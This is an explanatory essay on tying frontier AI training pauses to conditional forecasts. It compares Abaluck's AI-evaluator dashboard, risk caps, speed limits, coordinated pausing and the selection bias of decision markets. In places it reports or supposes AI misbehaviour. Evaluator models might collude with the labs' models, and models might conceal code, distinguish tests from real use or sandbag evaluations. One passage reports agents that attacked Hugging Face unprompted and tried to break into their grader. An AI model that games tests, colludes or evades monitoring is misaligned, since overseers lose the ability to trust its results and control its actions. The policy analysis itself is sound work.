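# Conditional forecasts as a basis for pausing or continuing frontier AI training

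## What it means to tie a training decision to a conditional forecast

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if someone takes a stated action. Companies that build the most capable AI models, and governments that might regulate them, could use such forecasts to decide whether training of a new model should start, wait or stop.

Suppose a lab plans to train a model with ten times the computing power of its last one. Nobody can test the new model because it does not exist yet. The staff know how the previous model did on tests for dangerous abilities, and they have some idea how much revenue and how much of their lead over competitors they would lose by delaying. They could ask forecasters how likely the new model is to be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and agree in advance to stop the run if the probability is above some level. Whether this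 is a sensible way to decide depends on how accurate the forecasts are and whether the lab has asked for the right ones.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to tie training decisions to conditional forecasts: decision-makers have made little use of forecasts, partly because the forecasts do not show how a decision would change the outcome, and conditional questions could. But the paper also advises readers to use forecasts for structuring scenarios and warns against optimising around point estimates. A rule that halts a training run at a given percentage is hard to reconcile with that advice.

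### The run and the tests

Compute means both the chips, software and data centres that AI development needs and the amount of calculation they perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A frontier training run trains a model meant to be among the most capable in existence. It begins with pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Post-training then refines the model. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good outputs and penalise bad ones, for instance by checking whether its answer to a mathematical problem is correct.

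How a lab splits compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning matters to a forecaster. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) traces many of today's most important abilities to reinforcement learning, including extended reasoning and acting as an agent. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, reinforcement learning took compute equal to 3.75% of that used in pre-training. In the scaling law of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the total compute budget. A forecaster who knows only that a lab will use ten times the compute therefore doesn't know what kind of model the lab will get.

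It also leaves out better algorithms and data, which let a lab reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers account for these with effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The essay's author guesses that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If our lab trains a year after its last run with ten times the raw compute, its effective compute grows about a hundredfold, but the interval runs from 20 to 500 times, so a forecaster can't judge the increase well from the size of the data centre alone.

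The lab fears that the new model will cross a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability at which the lab's own policy or a regulation calls for stronger safeguards. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example in which the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

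A capability evaluation tests how near a model is to such a level. Ideally, researchers would give novices a laboratory and the model, give a control group only the laboratory, and count the successes in each group. Evaluators can't let people build real weapons, so they substitute a harmless pathogen or, far more often, ask the model questions that are strictly easier than the feared task. Failure on these questions is evidence of safety, but success is ambiguous because the model may have memorised similar problems and may still be useless in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes failure weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

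### Four different statements about risk

P(outcome | action) is the probability of an outcome given an action. Suppose forecasters estimate a 20% chance that at least one lab will have a model over the threshold by the end of next year if our lab starts its training run, and a 5% chance if it does not. If they also think there is a 60% chance that our lab will start, their unconditional forecast is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%. That forecast may interest outside observers, but it is of little use to our lab in deciding whether to start, because it already includes a guess about what the lab will do.

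Once a model exists, evaluators can measure it by running it. They may misread the results, but they no longer have to predict what the training will produce. A conditional forecast has to account for both the uncertainty about what training will produce and the uncertainty in interpreting test results.

A conditional forecast also differs from a causal claim, which is about the difference the action itself makes. If a lab starts training runs only when its safety team is satisfied, P(harm | start) will be low partly because a start is evidence that the team's findings were reassuring. The risk from starting a run regardless of those findings could be much higher.

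A conditional forecast needs to define its outcome as carefully as its action. "The model passes a certain test", "the model crosses the threshold" and "people die" are three different outcomes, and turning a forecast of one into a forecast of another requires a further probability. If the run has a 40% chance of producing a dangerous ability, and that ability, once present, has a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe, the run carries an 8% risk of catastrophe by that route. Records of past models can inform the 40% but provide very little evidence about the 20%.

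### Resolving and scoring a forecast

Resolving a forecast means establishing whether the outcome occurred, which requires exact wording. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) says the wording must specify the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the geographic scope, and the causal role of the model. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model named GPT-7 through a general programming interface before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident anywhere in the world that kills at least a million people by June 1, 2029, with access to the model as a necessary or substantial cause. This is about as precise as such a question can get, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a substantial cause.

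If OpenAI releases the model a week late, or with the safeguards, the condition is not met and the forecast never resolves. Every conditional forecast has this limit. A lab either starts its training run or does not, so the forecast for the action it did not take cannot be checked.

The usual measure for forecasts that do resolve is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. If she believes 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she instead said 10% to please her employer, her expected score would be 0.17, and if she said 40%, it would be 0.20. She gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes, and a scoring formula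 with that property is called a proper scoring rule.

The property helps only where questions resolve often. Suppose the true risk is 8%, and one forecaster says 8% while another says 5%. When nothing happens, which is most of the time, the forecaster who said 5% gets the better score. On average, the more accurate forecaster scores better by only 0.0009 per question, and it would take about 1,300 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error. Nobody will observe 1,300 frontier training runs. Abaluck proposes testing forecasters on events that resolve more often, such as release dates, benchmark results of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster. That would screen out bad forecasters, but it would not show that a good record on release dates carries over to catastrophes.

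Betting is another way to get these forecasts. A decision market is a set of betting markets, one for each possible action. Traders in each market bet on what will happen if that action is taken, and the prices guide the choice. After the choice, the organiser cancels and refunds the bets on every other action, which are called voided bets.

Forecasts can also be performative, meaning that publishing them changes the probability of what they predict. For example, if a lab publishes an 8% risk of disaster and its engineers respond with better safeguards, the risk falls and the forecast looks too high in hindsight.

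### Waiting for the capability or acting on the forecast

A decision rule fixes in advance which action follows from which evidence. In an if-then commitment, the first kind that AI companies adopted, the developer delays deployment or further development until certain safeguards are in place if a model has a given dangerous capability. The "if" refers to something testers have observed.

Much of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models within a year can sign the same commitment as people who never expect them, because the sceptics believe it will require little of them beyond the testing. Painter (2025) makes this point in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, drawing on his experience as policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and advises companies on such policies. He adds that a written commitment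 moves money and staff into security work well before any threshold is near.

Abaluck objects that the capability on the list may be a poor proxy for danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change in something nobody measured. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that checking afterwards does not work when a single failure is irreversible. A lab can instead stop before the dangerous model exists by using a forecast trigger, a decision rule that requires a pause, a review or more safeguards once a forecast probability crosses a set level.

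A forecast trigger relies on weaker evidence than an if-then commitment, and it loses a political advantage. Sceptics can sign an if-then commitment without agreeing about the future, but under a forecast trigger, whoever picks the forecasters or the trigger level largely decides whether the run goes ahead. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed.

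In practice the two kinds of rule overlap. The Carnegie Endowment recommends a buffer that requires safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is near, and judging that it is near is a kind of forecast. OpenAI's early Preparedness Framework required security measures for risk levels that its models had reached or "are forecasted to reach". In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons, although nobody had observed that capability.

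### Which decision the forecast is for

"Pause" can mean not starting a training run, stopping one under way, keeping a finished model from the company's own staff, or not releasing it. The evidence differs in each case, and so do the harms a pause can prevent.

Before the run starts, the lab has spent the least and knows the least. During the run it can test intermediate versions of the model, and each test can replace part of the original forecast with a measurement. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that earlier company frameworks called for such tests at every doubling of effective compute at OpenAI, every fourfold increase at Anthropic and every sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. If the new run is a hundredfold increase, a lab that tests at every doubling will test the model six or seven times during the run, and one that tests at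 every sixfold increase will test it twice.

Internal use warrants its own forecast because harm can occur before release. Thieves could steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), employees could misuse it, or the model could speed up AI research beyond what people can monitor. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a sufficiently powerful model might escape control before its training is complete. A forecast conditional on release would miss all of these risks. Some releases are also harder to reverse than others, since a company can withdraw a model that customers use through its servers but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

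*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows, and state hazard, the danger that accumulates each month that a model of a given strength is in use. Halting training removes the step hazard while the halt lasts, but models already in service continue to produce state hazard. If that is the lab's main danger, a pause in training addresses the wrong decision.

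### When a pause pays

Suppose the lab has its forecasts and trusts them. A pause is worth its price when

(P(harm | continue) − P(harm | pause)) × harm > cost of delay.

Suppose the harm is 100 units and the loss from delay is 2. If the risk is 8% with the run and 5% without it, pausing avoids 3 units of expected harm, so the lab should pause. If the risk without the run is instead 7%, pausing avoids only 1 unit, so the lab should go ahead.

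The forecast for continuing is 8% in both cases. A trigger set at 7% on that forecast alone would lead to a pause in both, and one of those pauses would be a mistake.

The risk under a pause can stay high because somebody else builds the model. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading American companies halted, a rival would need about a year to catch up. Painter describes developers asking what they should do when dangerous systems are already available elsewhere and stopping would not lower the risk and might raise it. Early drafts of the if-then approach addressed this with an escape clause that lets a developer continue if it warns the authorities that the overall risk has become intolerable. The clause is meant for cases where P(harm | pause) has risen close to or above P(harm | continue).

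That risk also depends on the kind of pause the lab has in mind. A three-month pause needs a separate forecast from an eighteen-month one, and the forecast also depends on whether the idle chips serve customers or run safety research. Estimates can differ widely even when two scenarios start from the same risk. The AI Futures Project assumes, for illustration, that if development continues at full speed, there is a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover in the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Regulation that still kept the United States ahead of China might lower that to around 40%. Gan builds an economic model on the same 75%. In it, a lab puts all its compute into safety research before resuming development, which leaves an 8% risk if safety research is at least as productive as that policy requires. The delay is capped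 at twelve months to represent the lead over a rival, but the model doesn't include the rival itself. Most of the disagreement is about how much such measures would reduce the risk, which the shared 75% figure doesn't capture.

The size of the harm matters too. Gan estimates that customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services on the slower path, but doesn't put risk and cost in the same units. Dividing the 13% by the 67 percentage points of avoided risk shows that the slower path is worthwhile if the catastrophe would do harm equal to more than about a fifth of that five-year value. Since the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, almost any valuation of the harm would exceed that. In the toy example, if the harm rises from 100 to 1,000, even the drop from 8% to 7% is worth 10 units, against a cost of 2. For the gravest outcomes, then, the cost of delay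 is nearly irrelevant, and the decision depends on whether a pause lowers the risk by enough for forecasters to detect.

Abaluck accepts that forecasts of how a given intervention would change the risk are, in principle, more relevant to a decision. But he bases his trigger on the risk of continuing, because an intervention's effect depends heavily on its details, and he argues that a high risk at least means some action is needed. That is fair where an effective action exists. But if the risk is 8% if the lab continues and 7% if it stops alone, the risk of continuing is still high, and the lab would do better to spend its money on safeguards or on reaching an agreement with its rival than on stopping alone.

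## Proposals to pause or resume training when forecast risk crosses a line

In June 2026 the economist Abaluck turned the idea of a forecast trigger into a scheme that a government could run. He argues that companies would not suffer all the harm from a catastrophe, so someone outside them must be able to stop the work, and that an outsider can judge the risk in time only by seeing what happens inside the labs. He proposes that AI systems do most of the monitoring.

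### AI evaluators with access to every lab

Abaluck proposes that a government agency, or a body under contract to one, build several forecasting systems, which he calls evaluators, on top of frontier models. The evaluators would have read-only access to every frontier lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the lab continues its current and planned research. A dashboard would track these probabilities, and the regulator would intervene once they crossed a set level. Abaluck thinks the most natural intervention is to pause frontier development while human auditors examine the lab. Work would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

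He prefers AI models because they can revise a forecast whenever a lab changes something and can cover more questions than betting markets, which need traders for each one. By his own figures, the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Superforecasters would therefore supply the forecasts until the models match them, though less often than models could.

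If an evaluator built on Anthropic's Claude could read OpenAI's code, Anthropic might be able to copy that code. To prevent this, Abaluck would run the evaluators in secure environments with no outbound connection, releasing only the probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator. He also worries that evaluators might collude with the models they watch, for instance by giving misleading forecasts in exchange for favours. To reduce that risk, he would use evaluators from several developers and keep the labs from knowing which ones are in use.

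Each forecast is conditional on the lab doing what it has permission to do or has asked to do. In Abaluck's question about a biological disaster after the release of GPT-7, the condition is a general release without safeguards such as training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, screening the customers who make them, and setting tiers of access.

Because that question has a fixed deadline, its forecast would be a poor guide for a regulator deciding when to end a pause. If releasing the model brings a 1% chance of disaster each month, a release twelve months before the deadline carries an 11.4% risk by that date, and a release six months before it carries a 5.9% risk. The forecast would fall by about half during a six-month pause even if nobody had made the model safer. The dashboard avoids this problem because each of its forecasts always covers the same length of time.

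### Where to draw the line

Abaluck leaves the probability that should trigger a pause to separate analysis. He writes that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year clearly calls for immediate action, but that a much smaller risk might too. Companies have done little to define how much risk they will tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives every company it covers less than 25% of the available marks for this. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

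The AI Futures Project proposes capping each company's existential risk at, for example, 1% per month. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The 1% figure comes from the 40% total risk that the group thinks the United States could reach while staying ahead of China. Three companies at 1% a month reach 40% in about 17 months. The group calls this enormously high and notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A monthly cap also doesn't limit the total risk. If the three companies took 30 months at the same rate, the total would be about 60%, so a regulator that slows development would have to lower the monthly cap to keep the total at 40%.

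The method of combining forecasts can matter as much as the threshold. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the separate risks. If five independent disasters each have a 3% chance, that figure is 3%, below a 5% threshold, even though the chance of at least one disaster is 14%. He also doesn't say how to combine forecasts from evaluators who disagree. If four say 2% and one says 20%, the average is 5.6% and the median is 2%, so only the average would cross the 5% threshold.

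A dashboard that updates often will also produce false alarms. If random variation gives each weekly reading a 2% chance of crossing the line, and the readings are independent, a lab has about a 65% chance of an unwarranted pause within a year. Abaluck requires the risk to fall for a fixed period before work resumes, but doesn't require it to stay high for any period before work stops. Adding that requirement would reduce false alarms but slow the response to real ones.

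A pause may also outlast the lab's lead. Gan modelled a risk ceiling close to 1% a month and a promise to delay no milestone by more than twelve months. Without protection, the most advanced model in his scenario carries about 57 times the risk the ceiling allows. Even if the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, it needs at least 17.2 months to close that gap. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the twelve-month limit. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a regulator can't promise in advance both to hold the risk below the line and to let the lab resume before a rival catches up.

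### Speed limits that move with the evidence

Abaluck says his scheme aims to set appropriate speed limits, citing Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad, and the further it is scaled, the more society gains or loses accordingly. People learn which it is partly by scaling, which risks irreversible harm, and partly by waiting, which delays the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more eager to scale. If society's payoff is v, the firm's is g(v), where g is an increasing convex function with g(0) = 0. This covers a firm that takes an outsized share of the gains or bears only part of the harm.

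An example with invented numbers shows how a firm's interest in waiting can conflict with society's. Suppose full-scale use of a technology brings society a benefit of 10 a year if the technology is good and does harm worth 30 a year if it is bad. The chance that it is bad is 20%, and the decision covers two years. Scaling at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a year to society, or 4 in all. If waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is good, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because society would then scale up only a good technology. A firm that gets the full benefit but bears half the harm expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 a year from scaling at once, or 10 in all. It won't wait, because waiting is worth only 8 to it.

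Koh and Sanguanmoo's main theorem is that the regulator should cap scale at each date, adjust the cap as information arrives, and let the firm choose any scale below it. To find the cap, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. No tax or other rule in the model gives society a better worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn and all preferences of the form g(v).

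The firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't, in which case society can do no better than the regulator's own best path, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The harder part of the proof shows that the cap never delivers less. The firm is keener on scaling than society is, so if it chooses to go slower than the cap, its caution serves society as well. A second theorem, for a finite number of technology levels, establishes that among rules with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would never later have reason to replace.

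In this model, a pause is a period when the cap doesn't rise, and it ends when the regulator's information justifies a higher one. This gives some support to Abaluck's idea of tying resumption to new forecasts, but none to a fixed probability threshold. In the example above, the forecast is 20% whether or not a year's wait would reveal anything, but if it would reveal nothing, waiting is worth only 2 and the firm should scale at once.

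To apply the theorem, a regulator would need a probability that the technology is bad, a valuation of the gains and losses at each scale, an estimate of how much it would learn by waiting or by scaling, and a measure of scale that it could enforce. Forecasters could supply the probability and perhaps part of the estimate of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them.

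Their model also has only one firm. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several labs that compete for leadership and share the danger. In his calibration, racing carries more catastrophe risk than following a common rule. Competition for the lead accounts for 65% of that extra risk when full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% when it carries a 25% chance. A cap on a single lab would leave most of that competition in place.

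### Paying traders for forecasts

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) propose in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* that AI labs, large technology companies and donors fund betting markets on what AI will do. Few such markets exist. Firms have shown little demand for insurance against AI's effects on jobs, and traders who lock money into a five-year contract give up interest they could earn elsewhere. Sponsors would pay participants to post offers so that others have someone to trade with, while the traders who set the price would risk their own money. The contracts would cover AI benchmark results, as well as employment and wages by occupation one, two and five years ahead.

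In their account, a good contract has an outcome that anyone can check, rests on data that will keep appearing in the same form, concerns something too large for a trader to manipulate, and interests enough people. They reject any contract on whether AI "caused" something, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The same objection applies to Abaluck's GPT-7 question, which depends on the model's causal role. Contracts that meet the criteria, such as those on employment in a given occupation, are little help in deciding whether to stop a training run, and they aren't conditional on any lab's action. Abaluck would use market prices only as one input to his evaluators.

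He also cites Fradkin and colleagues when he suggests that labs run internal markets and give employees money that they must trade with. Their essay proposes only public markets, but internal ones are attractive because staff know things that outsiders don't. Staff can also influence the outcome. For example, an employee who bets on a release date may be able to delay the release. In *Well-capitalized prediction markets for measuring AI's economic impacts*, a request for funds to design a pilot, Fradkin and Karger consider barring employees of frontier companies from the public markets. They asked for $250,000 for four months of design work, estimated that the full scheme would cost about $10 million, and had raised nothing when they posted the request.

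### Pausing after a failed test

Other schemes take effect only after a test result. Holden Karnofsky describes this approach in the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments and in a second paper, published in December 2024, on "tripwire capabilities", which are abilities that require particular safeguards once a model has them. Both papers mostly concern what a developer should do about its own models, but if one lab's model turns out to be dangerous, similar models elsewhere may be too.

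Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a five-step process. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work. During the pause, the first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold stricter than the one that caused the pause, so that the model has to pass harder and more varied tests.

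Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause triggered by test results, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause and who ends it. In a voluntary scheme, only public pressure holds developers to the pause, and each decides for itself when to resume. Developers could instead sign a contract with penalties and decide together when to resume. A single auditor could test everyone's models and give permission to resume, or a law could leave the decision to a regulator. Alaga and Schuett find the single auditor particularly promising, as a compromise between what would be best for society and what developers might accept. They also warn that a pact between competitors to stop work might break antitrust law, that a developer that runs its own tests can arrange to stay just below the threshold, and that a lab that has fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. They don't say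 where the danger threshold should lie, so someone would still have to set it, as with a pause triggered by forecasts.

In 2023, supporters of conditional pauses were arguing mainly against an immediate ban on models stronger than GPT-4. They argued that a pause triggered by a failed test would come later, when safety researchers have more capable models to study, and that more people would accept a rule that stops only models that look dangerous. They conceded that a blanket ban is simpler and harder to game. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar point about timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time, whereas they can learn much from current ones.

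Amodei still rejects a pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls for legal speed limits on AI that improves AI. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which may get longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026). A fixed wait requires no forecast, but it is equally long for harmless and dangerous models.

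| Proposal | Who judges the danger | Event | Actions the forecast covers | What it triggers | How a pause ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abaluck | AI evaluators, with superforecasters at first | Named disasters within 1 to 12 months | Continuing; during a pause, resuming | Regulatory review or a pause | Forecast risk of resuming falls for a fixed period |
| AI Futures Project | Outside assessors | Existential catastrophe | The company's planned work | The company must get below a cap, such as 1% a month | Assessed risk drops below the cap |
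| Koh and Sanguanmoo | The regulator | The technology proves harmful | Every possible path of scaling | A cap on scale | New information justifies a higher cap |
| Fradkin and colleagues | Traders | Jobs, wages, benchmark results | None | Nothing automatic | Does not apply |
| Alaga and Schuett | Testers | A model fails tests for dangerous abilities | None | A pause at all participating labs | The model reaches a stricter safety threshold |
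| Karnofsky's if-then commitments | Testers | A model has a listed ability | None | A delay in release or further development | Safeguards are in place |

### A probability is easier to dispute than a test result

The case for acting on forecasts is that tests may come too late or miss the danger. Testing can also be dangerous itself. Alaga and Schuett compared some evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more harmful to study it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked, and tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei gives this incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. A rule that waits for an evaluation's result offers no protection while the evaluation is running. A forecaster with access to a lab's notes could react to a new training method before it had produced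 anything.

However, an auditor cannot check a forecast of 6% by repeating it, as they could a failed test, and a lab that stands to lose billions will readily find an expert who says 4%. The AI Futures Project acknowledges most of these problems with its own risk cap. It expects companies to pressure the assessors, and it warns that a government could use the cap to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that a judgement was biased. It would therefore begin with cruder rules, such as a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, or a ban on using models less than nine months old for AI research. Gan's comparison of such rules shows why they are easier to enforce. A regulator can enforce a full pause by checking that no computing power is being used to train or improve models, and the age limit by checking which model the researchers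 use, but to enforce a risk ceiling it must know the risk itself.

Abaluck's security measures make this problem worse, because a lab ordered to stop can't answer the evaluators' reasoning if it stays sealed. A regulator could limit the damage by letting a high forecast trigger extra tests or a human audit, which do little harm if the forecast is wrong, and by requiring stronger evidence before it halts a run. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a plan from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, describes an alternative to a halt. It would set thresholds for severe risk from automated AI research and give companies that cross them incentives to move resources from the riskiest work into safety or wider use of existing AI.

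### What a lab could hide

If a forecast can trigger a pause, labs have a reason to keep bad news from the forecaster. Abaluck would punish deliberate concealment with large fines, loss of permission to train or deploy models, and criminal charges, and he would have auditors check that the evaluators see everything. These penalties would deter people from deleting files, but they would do less to stop researchers who know that evaluators read their notes from discussing a worrying result aloud instead of writing it down.

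The models might also hide things. Abaluck doubts that anyone can fully prevent a frontier model from concealing code, and he wants evaluators to account for this in their forecasts. If evaluators raised their risk forecasts whenever records seemed incomplete, labs would have a reason to be open, but labs that were merely disorganised would also be penalised. Pauses triggered by test results have a similar weakness, because a company can make a model underperform on purpose. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, but auditors have no comparable way to check for records that were never written.

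### No pilot so far

No lab or government appears to have tried Abaluck's scheme, and nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to it. Some of the access the scheme needs now exists. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-like access, and Amodei reports that this work has begun. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also from September, encourages similar steps across the industry, though Gan notes that it sets no limit on speed.

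Evaluators with access to companies' internal information do not yet have to produce probabilities. The AI Futures Project points out that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for which companies shared such information, contains no numerical risk estimates. A lab could run a first pilot without giving anyone the power to stop training. Before each training run, the evaluators would record forecasts of test results and security incidents, and the lab would score the forecasts a few months later.

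## Theory: why a decision market can favour the wrong action

A decision market would give a lab forecasts for both pausing and continuing, whereas a trigger based only on the risk of continuing gives no forecast for pausing. The economist Robin Hanson first posted the idea in April 1996. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he describes it as combining two older ideas, that speculative markets are good at pooling scattered information and that information is valuable mainly when it informs a particular decision. He calls government by such markets futarchy. Critics have since found that a decision market's prices can mislead a decision-maker even when every trader is rational and well informed.

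### How the market makes a choice

Suppose a lab is halfway through a training run and has to continue or pause. Each action has its own market, where a contract pays $1 if the model causes serious harm within a year, so a price of 5 cents is a forecast of 5%. Trading stops at an announced time, and the lab takes the action with the lower price. If the lab pauses, the organiser refunds all bets on "continue". A year later, holders of "pause" contracts get $1 if the model has caused serious harm and nothing otherwise.

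The refund is what makes the price conditional. A trader who pays p for a "continue" contract expects to gain

P(continue) × (P(harm | continue) − p).

A trader profits by buying when the price is below P(harm | continue) and selling when it is above, however unlikely the lab is to continue, so trading should push the price towards that probability. In his lecture slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson gets a conditional probability without refunds by splitting a dollar into four claims. One pays if a country moves its troops and war follows. Its price divided by the price of a claim on the troop move gives the probability of war if the troops move.

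### What the choice reveals

If a lab acts on private information, its decision to continue reveals something about the model, as with the lab that starts runs only when its safety team is satisfied. A trader who wants to make money has to price in what the decision reveals as well as the effect of continuing.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model is safe. If it is safe, continuing brings a 1% chance of serious harm and pausing a 0.5% chance. If it is dangerous, the chances are 20% and 8%. The lab runs a private test that is right 90% of the time, and it pauses if the result indicates danger. Traders know all of this except the test result.

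| Test result | How often | Harm if the lab continues | Harm if the lab pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 74% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Bad | 26% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Average over both | 100% | 4.8% | 2.0% |

A bad result occurs for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 of all models get one. About 69% of the models with a bad result are dangerous, so the risk of harm after a pause is 0.69 × 8% + 0.31 × 0.5% = 5.7%. The same calculation for a good result gives a risk of 1.5% if the lab continues. Those are the two market prices, because the lab always pauses after a bad result and continues after a good one. Pausing lowers the risk in every row of the table, but anyone who read the difference between the prices as the effect of pausing would conclude that it nearly quadruples the risk. If the lab's board overruled a pause for that reason, the risk would rise from 5.7%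 to 14.2%.

Checking the market's track record wouldn't reveal the error, because over many such runs harm would follow 1.5% of continuations and 5.7% of pauses, matching the prices. The same problem arises with a superforecaster or an AI evaluator who answers a conditional question without seeing the test. The test doesn't have to be especially accurate, since in this example the order of the prices reverses once it is right about 68% of the time.

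Anders illustrated this with an election in a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong. Everyone in his example knows that the world is in one of seven equally likely states. Hillary Clinton wins in three of them and Jeb Bush in four. North Korea attacks the United States in two of the seven, whoever is president, so installing either candidate leaves the risk at 2/7. But one attack falls among Clinton's three states and the other among Bush's four, so the conditional probability of an attack is 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins. A market would therefore favour Bush, even though choosing him would not make an attack less likely. The election result and the attack are correlated because both depend on whether Kim Jong-un is still in power.

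Statisticians deal with a common cause by looking at each of its values separately. The chance of attack under either candidate is 1/2 if Kim is in power and zero if he has fallen. Weighting these by the 4/7 chance that he is in power gives the correct 2/7. Anders notes that a market would need separate contracts for every combination of such causes, and that the organiser would have to cancel nearly all of them. Ten yes-or-no causes make 1,024 combinations for each action. The method also fails in the lab example, because the market can't settle bets on what happens when the lab continues after a bad result if the lab never does so.

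### Hanson's replies

Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias and discussed it in a talk as early as 1999. In his post *Decision Selection Bias*, he concedes that conditional and causal estimates can differ, but only when the decision-maker uses information that the prices lack. He gives the example of a board that knows exactly what its company would be worth with and without the chief executive, while traders have only a rough idea. The prices favour keeping the executive, although the traders' best estimate favours dismissal. Hanson chose that example as a worst case and considers the problem rare overall.

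The problem is probably not rare for training runs. Labs test their models to find dangers that would change their decisions, and they keep many of the results private. The size of the bias still depends on how much worse a dangerous model is than a safe one, so private information about something like the marketing budget would barely move the prices.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight considers the flaw fundamental and devised two coin games to show it. Hanson works through them in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. In one, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and traders think there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. A day before trading ends, everyone learns which side it is. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 for heads, and refunds bets on the other coin. Before the news, a contract on B is worth almost $1,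 because the buyer wins if B always lands heads and gets a refund if it doesn't. B therefore has the higher price, even though traders think it is slightly less likely to land heads. After the news, prices adjust before trading ends, so the organiser chooses the right coin.

The other game removes that comfort. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30, ends trading at once on a 1, reveals B's nature on a 2, and otherwise does nothing. Half the time, then, the choice comes before the news. If B has the higher price until the news arrives, its fair price p solves

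½ × 0.59 × (1 − p) + ½ × (0.59 − p) = 0,

which gives 74 cents, against 60 for A. An organiser who has to choose before the news flips B. That sacrifices only one percentage point, but by the same arithmetic B would outbid A even if its chance of being the heads coin were 43%.

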